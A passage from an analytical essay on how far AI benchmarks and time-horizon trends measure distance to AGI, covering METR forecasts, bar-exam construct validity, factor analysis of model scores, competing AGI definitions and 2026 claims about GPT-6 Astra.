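| Work year, 99% success | September 2034 | August 2031 | October 2030 |

The dates span more than seven years, and the choice of target accounts for at least as much of that spread as the doubling time does. If the current horizon were off by a factor of 2.3, that would matter less, shifting each date by four to eight months. The 99% row is the least reliable because it extrapolates GPT-5's curve far beyond the success rates METR reports.

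None of these targets is AGI, and measuring the speed of progress toward them doesn't establish what would count as AGI. A system that succeeded half the time at programming tasks that take a person a year would be extraordinary, but anyone calling it AGI would still have to argue that programming is a good proxy for everything else.

### Tests chosen because they look within reach

People tend to write benchmarks that current models can almost do, because a test is of little use to developers if every model scores zero and of no use if every model scores 100%. The gaps on benchmarks may therefore keep closing quickly even if AGI remains far away, since researchers keep choosing the next task within reach. *General capability* similarly argues, in discussing the ECI, that the models largely shape which benchmarks exist.

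This objection seriously weakens the evidence from Kiela's chart, which includes only well-known benchmarks. It applies less to GAIA and the ARC tests, because their designers looked for tasks that were easy for people and hard for AI, and those gaps closed too. METR's measure avoids part of the problem because it bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to do it, which does not change when models improve. But METR's original tasks had to be ones that a program could score, so they may have been selected more by kind than by difficulty.

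### Trends that may break

Exponential growth never continues forever. METR considered fitting an S-shaped curve, which would level off, to the horizons, but rejected it because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. METR points out that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. For the same reason, the smooth growth so far doesn't rule out a nearby ceiling.

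AI progress has accelerated beyond its earlier trends. The slope of the ECI frontier roughly doubled in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, as the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noted in a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of that speedup to AI doing AI research.

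Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, has also begun to fall faster. OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. This is evidence against the idea that pretraining had little room left to improve, though predicting code better isn't the same as adapting to new tasks.

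If AI speeds up AI research, and the resulting better AI speeds it up further, even the shortest doubling time in the table is too long. Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. nostalgebraist doubts that the acceleration is compounding. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold, once, at different times, and Anthropic's later speedup might simply have come from adopting large-scale reasoning training after OpenAI did. In that case, the speedup would be a one-time change, and there would be no reason to expect it to compound.

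### Progress on tasks that are hard to check

Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The method works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Progress might therefore be fast where answers are easy to check and much slower in other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, doubling every two to six months. These results extend the trend beyond software, but a program can score all three kinds of task, so they don't show whether progress is as fast where answers are hard to check.

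METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizons are misleading even for programming and research. Using ECI scores to extend METR's trend, Naam gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But four months is a short record, and employees may give better agents harder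 work, which would hide some of the improvement.

Todd replies that critics confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. His best example is a benchmark by the nonprofit Redwood Research with more than a thousand arguments from philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models score each argument, and the benchmark compares their scores. Models still trail the experts but will match them in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. This is compatible with METR's result on philosophical arguments, which is about how well models do now.

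He also cites a test of research taste, in which a model designs experiments to improve another model. Better designs reach the same result with less computing power. Scores on this test began rising faster around the start of 2026. On Harvey's benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI-written passages to passages by famous authors more than half the time.

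Todd also gives commercial evidence. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, and books that are more than a quarter AI-generated now bring in about 10% of book revenue. These figures show that people will pay for the output, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with expert work. Benchmarks are limited too, because they can only track progress on tasks that have an agreed way of scoring. The work that is hardest to check, such as choosing a research direction that proves useful ten years later, barely appears in the data.

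Still, the evidence makes it hard to believe that AI improves only on tasks that can be checked automatically. Todd thinks tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, so the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer, and some skill carries over from tasks that are easier to check. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

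His one-year scenario is less well supported than his four-year one. It depends on AI discovering better learning algorithms, which he considers a checkable task because researchers can train a model with the new algorithm and measure the result. But someone first has to decide which ideas deserve an expensive training run, and that takes research taste, one of the abilities he suspects of lagging.

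## The view that benchmark scores do not measure distance to AGI at all

Some researchers doubt that benchmark scores measure something an AGI would need. Arguments from the width of a gap and from how fast it closes both assume that they do. Psychologists validate a test by checking that people who score high on it tend to have the ability it is meant to measure. That check does not carry over to a language model, which may reach the same answers in a different way. A model could match people on the test without having the ability, or fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability. On this view, neither a wide gap nor a closed one is much evidence about AGI.

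The problem is one of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers intend it to measure. The bar exam is the usual example because OpenAI prominently publicized GPT-4's result on it.

### The exam scores

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, has two halves worth 200 points each. One consists of 200 multiple-choice questions. The other consists of six essays and two longer writing tasks that supply all the law the candidate needs. The most common passing score is 270 out of 400. OpenAI reported 213 for GPT-3.5 and 298 for GPT-4, and gave percentiles for these and many other exams:

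| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 10th | 90th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 40th | 88th |
| GRE Verbal (graduate school admission) | 63rd | 99th |
| GRE Writing | 54th | 54th |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 31st–33rd | 99th–100th |
| AP English Literature (advanced high school) | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 12 (high school mathematics contest) | 4th–8th | 45th–66th |
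| AMC 10 (the same contest for younger students) | 10th–19th | 6th–12th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | Below 5th | Below 5th |

No human student has a profile of scores like GPT-4's. It ranked at the very top in the biology olympiad, yet scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, the average score from random guessing. It scored twice that on the harder AMC 12. A teacher could guess most of a human student's exam scores from two or three of them.

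The 90th percentile on the bar exam is also doubtful. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, points out that the exam's makers publish no percentiles and that OpenAI cited no source for its figure. It matches a chart for the February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, so they are an easy group to beat. Martínez compared the same score with other groups:

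| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. About 31% of first-time test takers score below 270. Leaving them out, GPT-4 beat this share of the people who passed:

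(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%

Martínez gives 48% in his abstract, the figure in his conversion table for a score of 300. The percentiles for first-time test-takers are estimates, because he had to assume a bell-shaped distribution and work out its spread from New York's pass rate.

The writing scores are the least certain. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's answers had no official rubric and no training in bar exam grading. They compared the answers with sample "good" answers from Maryland, whose own scores are unpublished. Still, 298 is well above the passing score, and Martínez replicated the multiple-choice result almost exactly. His re-analysis makes GPT-4's scores look like those of a middling lawyer instead of an outstanding one. It doesn't settle whether passing the exam means the same thing for GPT-4 as for a law graduate.

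### What a pass predicts

A graduate who passes the bar exam can also read a client's file, remember last week's meeting and learn from a mistake. The exam doesn't test these abilities because nearly every graduate has them. It only has to identify the graduates who know enough law. A pass therefore predicts competence in a graduate partly because graduates have these other abilities too. A model may pass without any of them. OpenAI lists as one of GPT-4's limitations that it "does not learn from experience".

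Martínez considers the exam a weak proxy for legal work even when people take it. It tests general law rather than the law of any one state, and legal work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions. People also take the exam without books, while GPT-4 had trained on so much text that it was effectively taking an open-book exam.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the general argument in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023). They treat memorization as a matter of degree. A model that has never seen a given question has probably seen many similar ones, so it can get by with shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs. That may not be enough when a court issues a new kind of decision, because there is little similar text to draw on. They add that any two bar exam questions are more like each other than either is like a lawyer's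 real tasks, and that professional exams put too much weight on subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at. They wanted researchers to study professionals using AI in their jobs instead.

They also cite an experiment by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who took a business school exam question and changed details that wouldn't confuse a person. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got the new version wrong. If a right answer depends on incidental wording, the score partly measures how familiar the wording is. But this was one question, and a reader commented that GPT-4 answered Mitchell's prompt correctly every time they tried it. Researchers can test for sensitivity to wording, and better models may lose it, so it is a reason to check a score rather than to ignore all scores.

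*Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, holds that passing the bar exam once gives little idea of how GPT-4 would handle real legal problems. The paper still calls GPT-4's performance "unquestionably impressive", since parts of the exam require candidates to draft memos about complex situations.

The objection matters less the closer a test is to the work people want done. The bar exam, MMLU and GPQA are proxies for jobs, but GAIA and WebArena consist of small jobs themselves. If someone wants the enrollment figure for a clinical trial, a model that finds it has done the job, however it went about it. GPT-4's failures on such questions showed directly that it could not do a kind of small job that people could. It remains uncertain how far results on GAIA's 466 questions generalize to all other jobs.

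### Benchmarks that researchers call general

Raji, Bender and colleagues wrote about that uncertainty before GPT-4, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The paper takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

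Raji and colleagues' main examples are ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, and the GLUE language tasks, where researchers treated success as progress towards general vision and general language understanding. They object that the designers had no theory of vision or language to guide their choice of tasks, and mostly used whatever was available. When benchmarks became common in speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, each one tested a specific job, so anyone could check whether a better score meant a better product, but "understanding language" is too vague a goal to check this way.

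The paper expressly excludes AGI and covers only claims of generality within one skill. But its argument seems to apply even more strongly to AGI, because representing everything people can do is harder than representing everything they can do with language.

The museum comparison is limited because a finite test can still be informative. Passing a driving test on a few local streets is some evidence that a person can drive on other streets. A small sample can represent a large whole if the people choosing it know roughly what the whole contains and choose fairly. But nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks from which to choose an AI benchmark. Students collected MMLU's questions from free online sources, and WebArena's tasks grew out of its creators' browser histories. Both may be good tests, but nobody can calculate how well they represent cognitive tasks as a whole.

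### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark designers deal with such problems. They narrowed 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then answered 21 questions about each article, covering the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the article's claims. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are short word problems, and the scoring checks whether the final answer matches exactly.

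Almost every article was weak in at least one of these areas. About 78% defined the ability they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 32% compared the results with a human baseline. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About 12% took all their tasks from data that happened to be at hand, and another 27% took some of their tasks from such data.

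Bean and colleagues use the AIME, a mathematics contest, to show what can go wrong with borrowed questions. The contest forbids calculators, so its authors choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it will do with large numbers, which language models handled poorly.

The review is evidence that the validity of most benchmarks is unproven, which is weaker than evidence that they are invalid. A test can measure the right thing even if its developers never argue that it does. Many of the ratings also depended on judgment. When two reviewers rated the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

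### What is easy to grade

In the same review, 81% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program compares the answer with a stored one, and 41% relied on it alone. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching takes few resources and gives consistent results, but it limits tests to questions with one short right answer.

The bar exam shows how much a result can depend on whether a benchmark includes only questions a machine can mark. A machine can mark the exam's multiple-choice half, but the written half needs trained graders, who first practice on 30 sample essays until their marks agree. Among first-time test takers, GPT-4 ranked at the 79th percentile on the multiple-choice half and the 42nd on the written half. A benchmark made only of the multiple-choice questions would have made GPT-4 look much closer to a good lawyer than the whole exam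 did.

The blog post *benchmarks distract us from what matters* (2025) notes that few people use language models for the contest mathematics and difficult science questions that are standard in benchmarks. Its author tried and failed to get support for benchmarks of emotional abilities, and describes a circle in which people regard an ability as unimportant because nobody measures it, and so nobody starts measuring it. The post also cites a review of AI in law by Kapoor and others, which found that the abilities with the most impact in legal work are the hardest to measure.

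Narayanan and Kapoor still hold a version of this view, though they now expect much more of AI. In 2023 they called the idea that ChatGPT could replace professionals "far-fetched". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents.

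Those rejections show that the chasm exists. To show that it is growing, Kapoor and colleagues would need to repeat the tests with newer models, as they plan to do. Benjamin Todd's evidence that AI is also improving at hard-to-check work counts against the claim that it is growing, although he too suspects that AI is improving more slowly at some of that work.

They also argue that people and organizations will determine how fast society changes more than AI's abilities will. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. This point is separate from construct validity, because a perfectly valid test of ability could show that AGI had arrived without showing when most people would notice.

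### Scores that rise and fall together

The main reply to this view is that scores on very different benchmarks are strongly correlated. Models that do well on law questions, for example, also tend to do well at programming. If each benchmark measured only its own narrow skill, we would have no particular reason to expect this.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. They expected two reasoning benchmarks to rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark would, but often found no difference. Accuracy rankings on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, were closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. A benchmark labelled "reasoning" may therefore not measure reasoning in particular. One would also expect these results if a single general ability explained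 most of the scores.

Psychologists found the same pattern in people over a century ago. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, with correlations that average 0.45 to 0.50. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce such correlations. In people, the largest factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences in scores, and psychologists call it general intelligence.

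In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) applied the method to 591 language models and 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. A test's loading measures how closely it follows the general factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains. A set of mathematics questions had the highest loading, 0.96, so the factor explained 92% of its variance. On average, the factor explained 65.6% of the variance across the 12 tests, well above the human figure.

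*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an even stronger general factor, which explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) instead found three factors: comprehension (33% of the variance), language modeling (31%) and reasoning (17%). It covered only 29 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), so the larger studies probably deserve more weight.

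A model's gain on one benchmark is evidence of gains on others, which is a good answer to the claim that scores mean nothing beyond the benchmark. Epoch AI can combine dozens of benchmarks into its Capabilities Index for the same reason.

### Whether the common factor is what AGI requires

A common factor isn't necessarily an ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size, vocabulary and running speed rise together because all three increase with age. Similarly, newer and larger language models tend to score higher on all benchmarks.

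Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, checked how much of the pattern comes from release dates. For 19 models and five benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA Diamond, the first component (a close relative of the general factor) explained 90% of the variance. When he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzed only how far each model was above or below the line, the figure fell to 77%. Improvement over time therefore explains part of the pattern, but most of it remains.

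Ilić and Gignac also found that a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values it learns in training) explained about a quarter of the variance in the general factor. This is a weak objection by itself, since larger models might score higher because they have more general ability. Shared training data is a more serious rival explanation. Krakauer notes that language models all learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that companies train them with the same well-known benchmarks in mind. Scores in law and chemistry could then rise together because better companies collect more text about both, rather than because the two subjects draw on a shared skill. Correcting for release dates doesn't rule this out.

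Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening as companies build specialized reasoning models. Among the newest models in his data, the first component explained only 64% of the variance on four benchmarks. But there were just four such models, and with so few, unrelated scores could easily produce a similar figure.

Ilić and Gignac chose not to call their factor artificial general intelligence. Their tests left out spatial ability, short-term memory and processing speed, which all matter in human intelligence tests. They also left open whether the models showed intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skills already learned, a distinction close to Chollet's between intelligence and skill.

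Factor analysis is also limited because it uses only the differences between models, and adding more models or benchmarks won't change that. If every model scored 30 points higher on a test, the correlations would stay the same, so they can't show how far the models are from people. The method also can't detect an ability that every current model lacks, even if AGI requires it, because a test on which every model scores zero has no differences to analyze.

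## What counts as AGI, and how far GPT-4 was from it on each definition

GPT-4 scored 15% on GAIA and a group of people scored 92%, which gives a fixed point to measure the gap against. AGI has no such agreed point, so how far GPT-4 was from it depends on the definition used. GPT-4 already qualified as AGI under some definitions and was very far from it under others.

### Google DeepMind's levels

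*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), by a Google DeepMind team that included Shane Legg, proposes a series of levels instead of a single threshold. It rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well. A general system's level is the performance it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

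| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | None |

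From Level 2 up, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English essays are compared only with those of people fluent in English. Morris and colleagues judged the language models of September 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding. They judged the models only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made them Level 1 overall.

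How far GPT-4 was from AGI depends on which level counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues thought Level 2 fitted many earlier definitions, while Level 4 was a better fit for OpenAI's. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGI, which corresponds to Level 1. GPT-4, at Level 1, was therefore AGI by their standard, one level short by many earlier definitions, and three levels short by OpenAI's. These gaps can't be converted into years, because progress between levels might be uneven, as Morris and colleagues warned.

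Morris and colleagues also provided no test for their ladder. They did not list the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass, except that it would probably be very high but below 100%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme treats generality as either "narrow" or "general", and proposed five degrees instead.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind's follow-up, is closer to a test that people could run. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same private tasks to AI systems and to a large sample of adults with at least a high-school education, then reporting the percentage of people each system beats on each faculty. The comparison group differs from the one in the 2023 paper. A system could beat half of all adults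 at programming and still be worse than nearly every programmer, so it could pass the 2026 paper's median without being Competent by the 2023 definition. Burnell and colleagues profiled only hypothetical systems, and they consider existing tests too patchy to profile real ones.

### t-AGI

In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a scale for AGI based on time. A t-AGI beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts, but not the AI, are limited to time t per task. A 1-minute AGI would have to beat them at tasks such as looking up facts or answering questions about a short video, and a 1-hour AGI at exams and most tasks in office jobs. A 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, since people can nearly always split longer projects into parts.

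Ngo thought that the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs and close to being 1-minute AGIs. His very rough guess was that t would grow tenfold every year and a half. Starting from one second, that gives

1.5 × log₁₀(3,600) ≈ 5.3 years

to a 1-hour AGI, and 10.3 years to a 1-year AGI if a work year is 2,000 hours. Two people could agree about GPT-4 and about the rate of progress and still give dates for AGI five years apart, because one means an hour and the other a year.

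METR's time horizon is a lower bar than t-AGI because it requires only 50% success, mostly on software tasks. METR put the best model of early 2025 at around 50 minutes, while *What is the t-AGI framework?*, an online explainer, described the systems of that spring as 1-minute AGIs that were getting close to one hour.

### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". To meet this definition, a system must do better than people, not just match them, and must work without someone watching over it. GPT-4 failed most of the small assistant tasks in the GAIA benchmark, so it was clearly not AGI in this sense.

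It is much harder to say how far away GPT-4 was. "Most" work could mean most jobs, most working hours or most wages, and these would give different answers. The charter's wording doesn't exclude manual work, but Morris and colleagues inferred that OpenAI didn't mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They object that some abilities have no clear market value, and that a system creates none until it is used. A law that kept AI out of hospitals would then make a system less of an AGI without changing what it can do.

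### A score out of 100

Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, later helped write the most detailed of these definitions. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores an AI on ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built by applying factor analysis to a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

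| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
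| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address someone mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities, for different reasons. The version that Hendrycks and colleagues rated could not handle images or sound. But GPT-4V, which accepts images, answered more than half of the MMMU questions in 2023, so it would probably have earned some points for vision. The zero for memory storage is more fundamental, and GPT-5 also scored zero there. Neither model's weights change after training, so what it learns in one conversation is gone in the next.

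People rate the models by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different raters may reach different totals. An earlier version of their paper gave GPT-5 58%, with one more point for working memory. The standard is also higher than "a well-educated adult" suggests. They say a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the tests, which most people with a college degree presumably haven't done.

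Nobody seems to have rated a 2026 model. In August 2026, the project page by Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. That November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its scores for a frontier model from the 2025 table.

#### How the weights shape the total

Equal weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues say themselves. With the same ratings and different weights, the totals change a great deal:

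| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for each ability | 27% | 57% |
| 20% each for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics; the other seven share 40% equally | 41% | 74% |
| 30% each for on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage; 5% for each of the others | 14% | 46% |

Someone who thinks school subjects matter most could say GPT-4 was two-fifths of the way to AGI, while someone who cares most about learning and reasoning would say one-seventh.

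A more basic objection is that adding points lets strength in one ability make up for total failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that an AI could score 90% with no long-term memory and be badly impaired by "amnesia". They recommend reporting all ten scores for this reason. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the average instead, using a formula with an adjustable exponent p:

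total = (average of scoreᵖ)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. When p is 0, it gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so one very low score greatly lowers the overall score. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 and gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%, its ordinary average would rise by only 3 points, from 58% to 61% (Fourati used the earlier ratings), while its geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%. The larger increase is more realistic if memory really is a bottleneck.

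A geometric mean is zero if any score in it is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with what is in effect a millionth of full marks. Using 1% instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to 39%. No human rater could tell a millionth from 1%, so the stricter totals are less exact than they look. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

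#### Why 27% is not 27% of the time

If GPT-4's 27% were the share of the time needed that had passed since AI research began at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, AGI would arrive in about 2203. The same calculation with GPT-5's 57% gives 2078, which is 125 years earlier, although the two models were released less than two and a half years apart.

Extending a straight line through the two scores is more sensible. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would pass 95% in September 2028. This assumes that every point is equally hard to gain. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, including those in vision, hearing and speed, but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models. A system with no memory storage can't score above 90%,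 so the date for 95% depends heavily on that ability, which did not improve at all between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. This forecast is close to the straight-line projection, but it rests on a judgment about how hard each gap is to close, which can't be worked out from the 57% total.

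### What a human score on GAIA means on each scale

Mialon and colleagues linked GAIA to two of these definitions. They suggested assessing a system that solves GAIA as a t-AGI, noting that people need roughly 6 to 17 minutes per question. They also wrote that it "would arguably be a competent General AI" on DeepMind's scale, one level above ChatGPT.

AI systems have since reached the human score on GAIA, but the benchmark is too narrow to support the second remark's implication that this amounts to Competent AGI, and to AGI by many of the older definitions. Its questions mostly involve finding information and combining it into a short answer. Competent AGI (Level 2) also requires learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, and GAIA doesn't test whether a system retains anything from one question to the next. The link to t-AGI has the same weakness. A 17-minute AGI would have to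 beat experts at most kinds of 17-minute task, but GAIA covers one kind and compares systems with non-experts.

GPT-4's score of 15% in 2023 was better evidence than the high scores are now, because it was enough to show that GPT-4 was not Competent at a common kind of office work. A score of 92% removes only that one objection to calling a system AGI.

Matching the human score on GAIA would be a small step towards AGI on OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform people, because GAIA covers little of the work people are paid to do. It may not count at all on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, who regard web search as a workaround that hides a model's unreliable memory. GAIA is designed for systems that search the web, as its human annotators did. A developer could therefore use better search tools to raise a system's GAIA score from 15% to the human score of 92% and barely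 change its score on the Hendrycks scale.

### Answers in 2026

*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI when it came out in September 2026. According to Axios, Greg Brockman personally thought the company had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves, and he ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

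*GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), recounts the history of the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Microsoft would have lost its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board had declared AGI, which the contract did not define. The companies later added a second trigger, a profit of around $100 billion, and in 2025 they added a panel of experts to check any declaration. In April 2026 they replaced these terms with fixed dates. The profit trigger was at least measurable, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

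OpenAI's other leaders gave different answers. About a week before the launch, according to the same article, chief executive Sam Altman told *TIME* that the company was not quite at AGI but by the end of the year would have an internal system he would call AGI. Around the same time, chief research officer Mark Chen said OpenAI was 80% of the way there. Chen's 80% is even harder to interpret than GPT-4's 27% because it has no stated scale.

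Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he didn't name a definition, a test or a threshold. By the definition in OpenAI's charter, the claim looks doubtful. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, according to 吴's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026). Those scores don't disprove the claim, because the definition compares AI with people, so people's results on the same work are needed too.

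Researchers who had used the term for years also disagreed. Musser (2026) asked several of them for the *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas, now a vice president at Google, still held that AGI had arrived with the first large language models, because they could do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, a demand for efficient learning much like Chollet's. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term, had been using Astra and found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

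### Evidence and choices of words

Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel could agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. No experiment will show whether AGI should require performance at the 50th percentile or the 99th, whether the comparison should be with all adults or with skilled ones, or whether a model that looks things up in its own notes has a memory. People have to choose, and their choices can move a forecast by years.

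Once people have chosen a definition, much of the rest can be tested. Burnell and colleagues' plan would show where a system ranks among ordinary adults on each faculty, if someone built the missing tests and paid for the human sample. Researchers could test long-term memory by teaching a system something new and checking whether it still uses it correctly weeks later. Testing OpenAI's definition would require a representative sample of paid work, with people and AI systems doing the same jobs under the same conditions. Nobody ran tests this broad on GPT-4 in 2023.

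## Whether a wider gap takes longer to close

Someone could argue from GPT-4's 15% score on GAIA that AGI is far away by assuming that wider gaps take longer to close. Most of the 2023 gaps have now closed or nearly closed, so we can test this assumption by comparing their widths with the time they took.

### The record of six benchmarks

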